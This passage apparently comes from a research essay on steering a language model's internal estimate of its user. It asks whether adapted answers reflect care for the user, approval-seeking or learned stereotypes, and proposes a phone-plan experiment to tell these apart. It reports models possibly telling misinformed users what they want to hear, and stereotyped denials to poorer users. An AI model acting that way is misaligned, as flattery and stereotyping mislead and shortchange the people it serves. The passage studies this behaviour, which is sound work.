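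Storing broad preferences worked a little better, because a preference such as vegetarianism pushes the answer to almost any question about food in the same direction. Stored preferences and circumstances shifted recommendations by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the remark was in the conversation. At twice the strength, Jumle's original judge, a language model, rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent. This result depends on the judge, since a majority vote of three judges from other model families found clear gains at that strength too.

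A user's age or expertise affects many answers in a similar way, so it is more like a broad preference than a specific fact such as a dog's name. Steering could therefore adapt a chatbot's manner to a child without giving it a belief it could reason from. Questions that depend on the user's age would help distinguish the two. If an edit towards "child" changed a belief, the model should answer that the user can't rent a car but can still borrow a library book.

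Jumle's result doesn't settle the matter for user attributes, because those edits were made near the end of the network, where few layers remain to combine a fact with a question. One small study also hints at the opposite conclusion, since steering towards the user's true age group helped Llama-3.2-3B produce the right code word.

### From using an estimate to having a motive

If an edit passes all of these tests, so that it changes the model's estimate of what the user wants and the answers change to match, then the model uses that estimate. It doesn't follow that the model wants to help or to please. The studies compared here don't address whether using the estimate is evidence of such wants, so the argument from here on goes beyond them.

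At least three things could lie behind the behaviour. The model might *care* about the user, in the limited sense that its answers follow what would actually benefit them. It might *seek approval*, in which case its answers follow what the user would like to hear. Or it might apply a *learned stereotype* and give whatever answers its training associated with such users, whether or not they help or please this one. (None of these requires feelings.)

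All three explanations usually predict the same behavior. A model that infers the user is a child may recommend gentler films because they are good for the child, because the child would like them, or because texts about children often mention them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they warn that suppressing the influence of age could remove protective adaptation along with stereotyping. Editing the model's estimate of age and checking whether its recommendations change doesn't show which explanation is correct, since all three predict the change.

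Some existing results make it less plausible that models adjust their answers out of care for the user. When Jin and colleagues had users state a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, before asking a factual question, GPT-4's accuracy fell about 7 points from 88.7%. A misinformed user benefits from a correct answer as much as anyone. The model might have been telling users what they wanted to hear. It might also have learned that people who believe one myth tend to voice others, or that one falsehood in a text tends to follow another, which wouldn't require a model of the user. The prompts also differed in length, averaging 26 words for the false beliefs and 15 for the true ones.

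Denying direct flights to Hawaii doesn't benefit a poorer traveller either, and it is hard to see why it would please one. If the denial wasn't just a mistake, a stereotype is the more likely explanation.

To separate the motives, an experiment needs a question on which they would lead to different answers. For example, a user could give their monthly data use and ask which of several phone plans would cost them least. The figures determine the right answer, so neither the user's hopes nor their age should affect it. The experimenter could change one thing at a time: the figures in the prompt, the model's estimate of which plan the user hopes to hear recommended, or its estimate of the user's age. The last two changes would be made by editing activations while keeping the text fixed.

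| Change | Care predicts | Approval-seeking predicts | Learned stereotype predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher data use in the prompt, so a larger plan is cheapest | Switch to the larger plan | Stay with the plan the user hopes for | Stay with the plan typical of the user's age |
| Edit towards "hopes to hear the premium plan" | No switch | Switch to the premium plan | No switch |
| Edit towards "over 70" | No switch | No switch | Switch to a basic plan |

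A real model would probably show a mixture, and the sizes of the shifts would indicate how much each tendency contributes. None of the studies compared here reports an experiment like this.

This experiment would be difficult to do well. The edits would have to be much more selective than those in the self-distillation study, which flipped over a third of the answers about attributes they didn't target. If the edit towards "over 70" also made the model infer that the user was hoping for a simple plan, approval-seeking would look like stereotyping. The edit to the user's hopes might also work like an instruction to recommend the premium plan, which a model could follow without seeking approval. The experimenter could test for this by having the answer go to a relative who will buy the plan, so that the user never sees it. Approval-seeking would then no longer change the recommendation, but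 an instruction still would.

A model's failure to act on an estimate also does not show why the model behaved as it did. Kwon's models might have offered unwanted feedback because it was useful, or because training had made it a habit.
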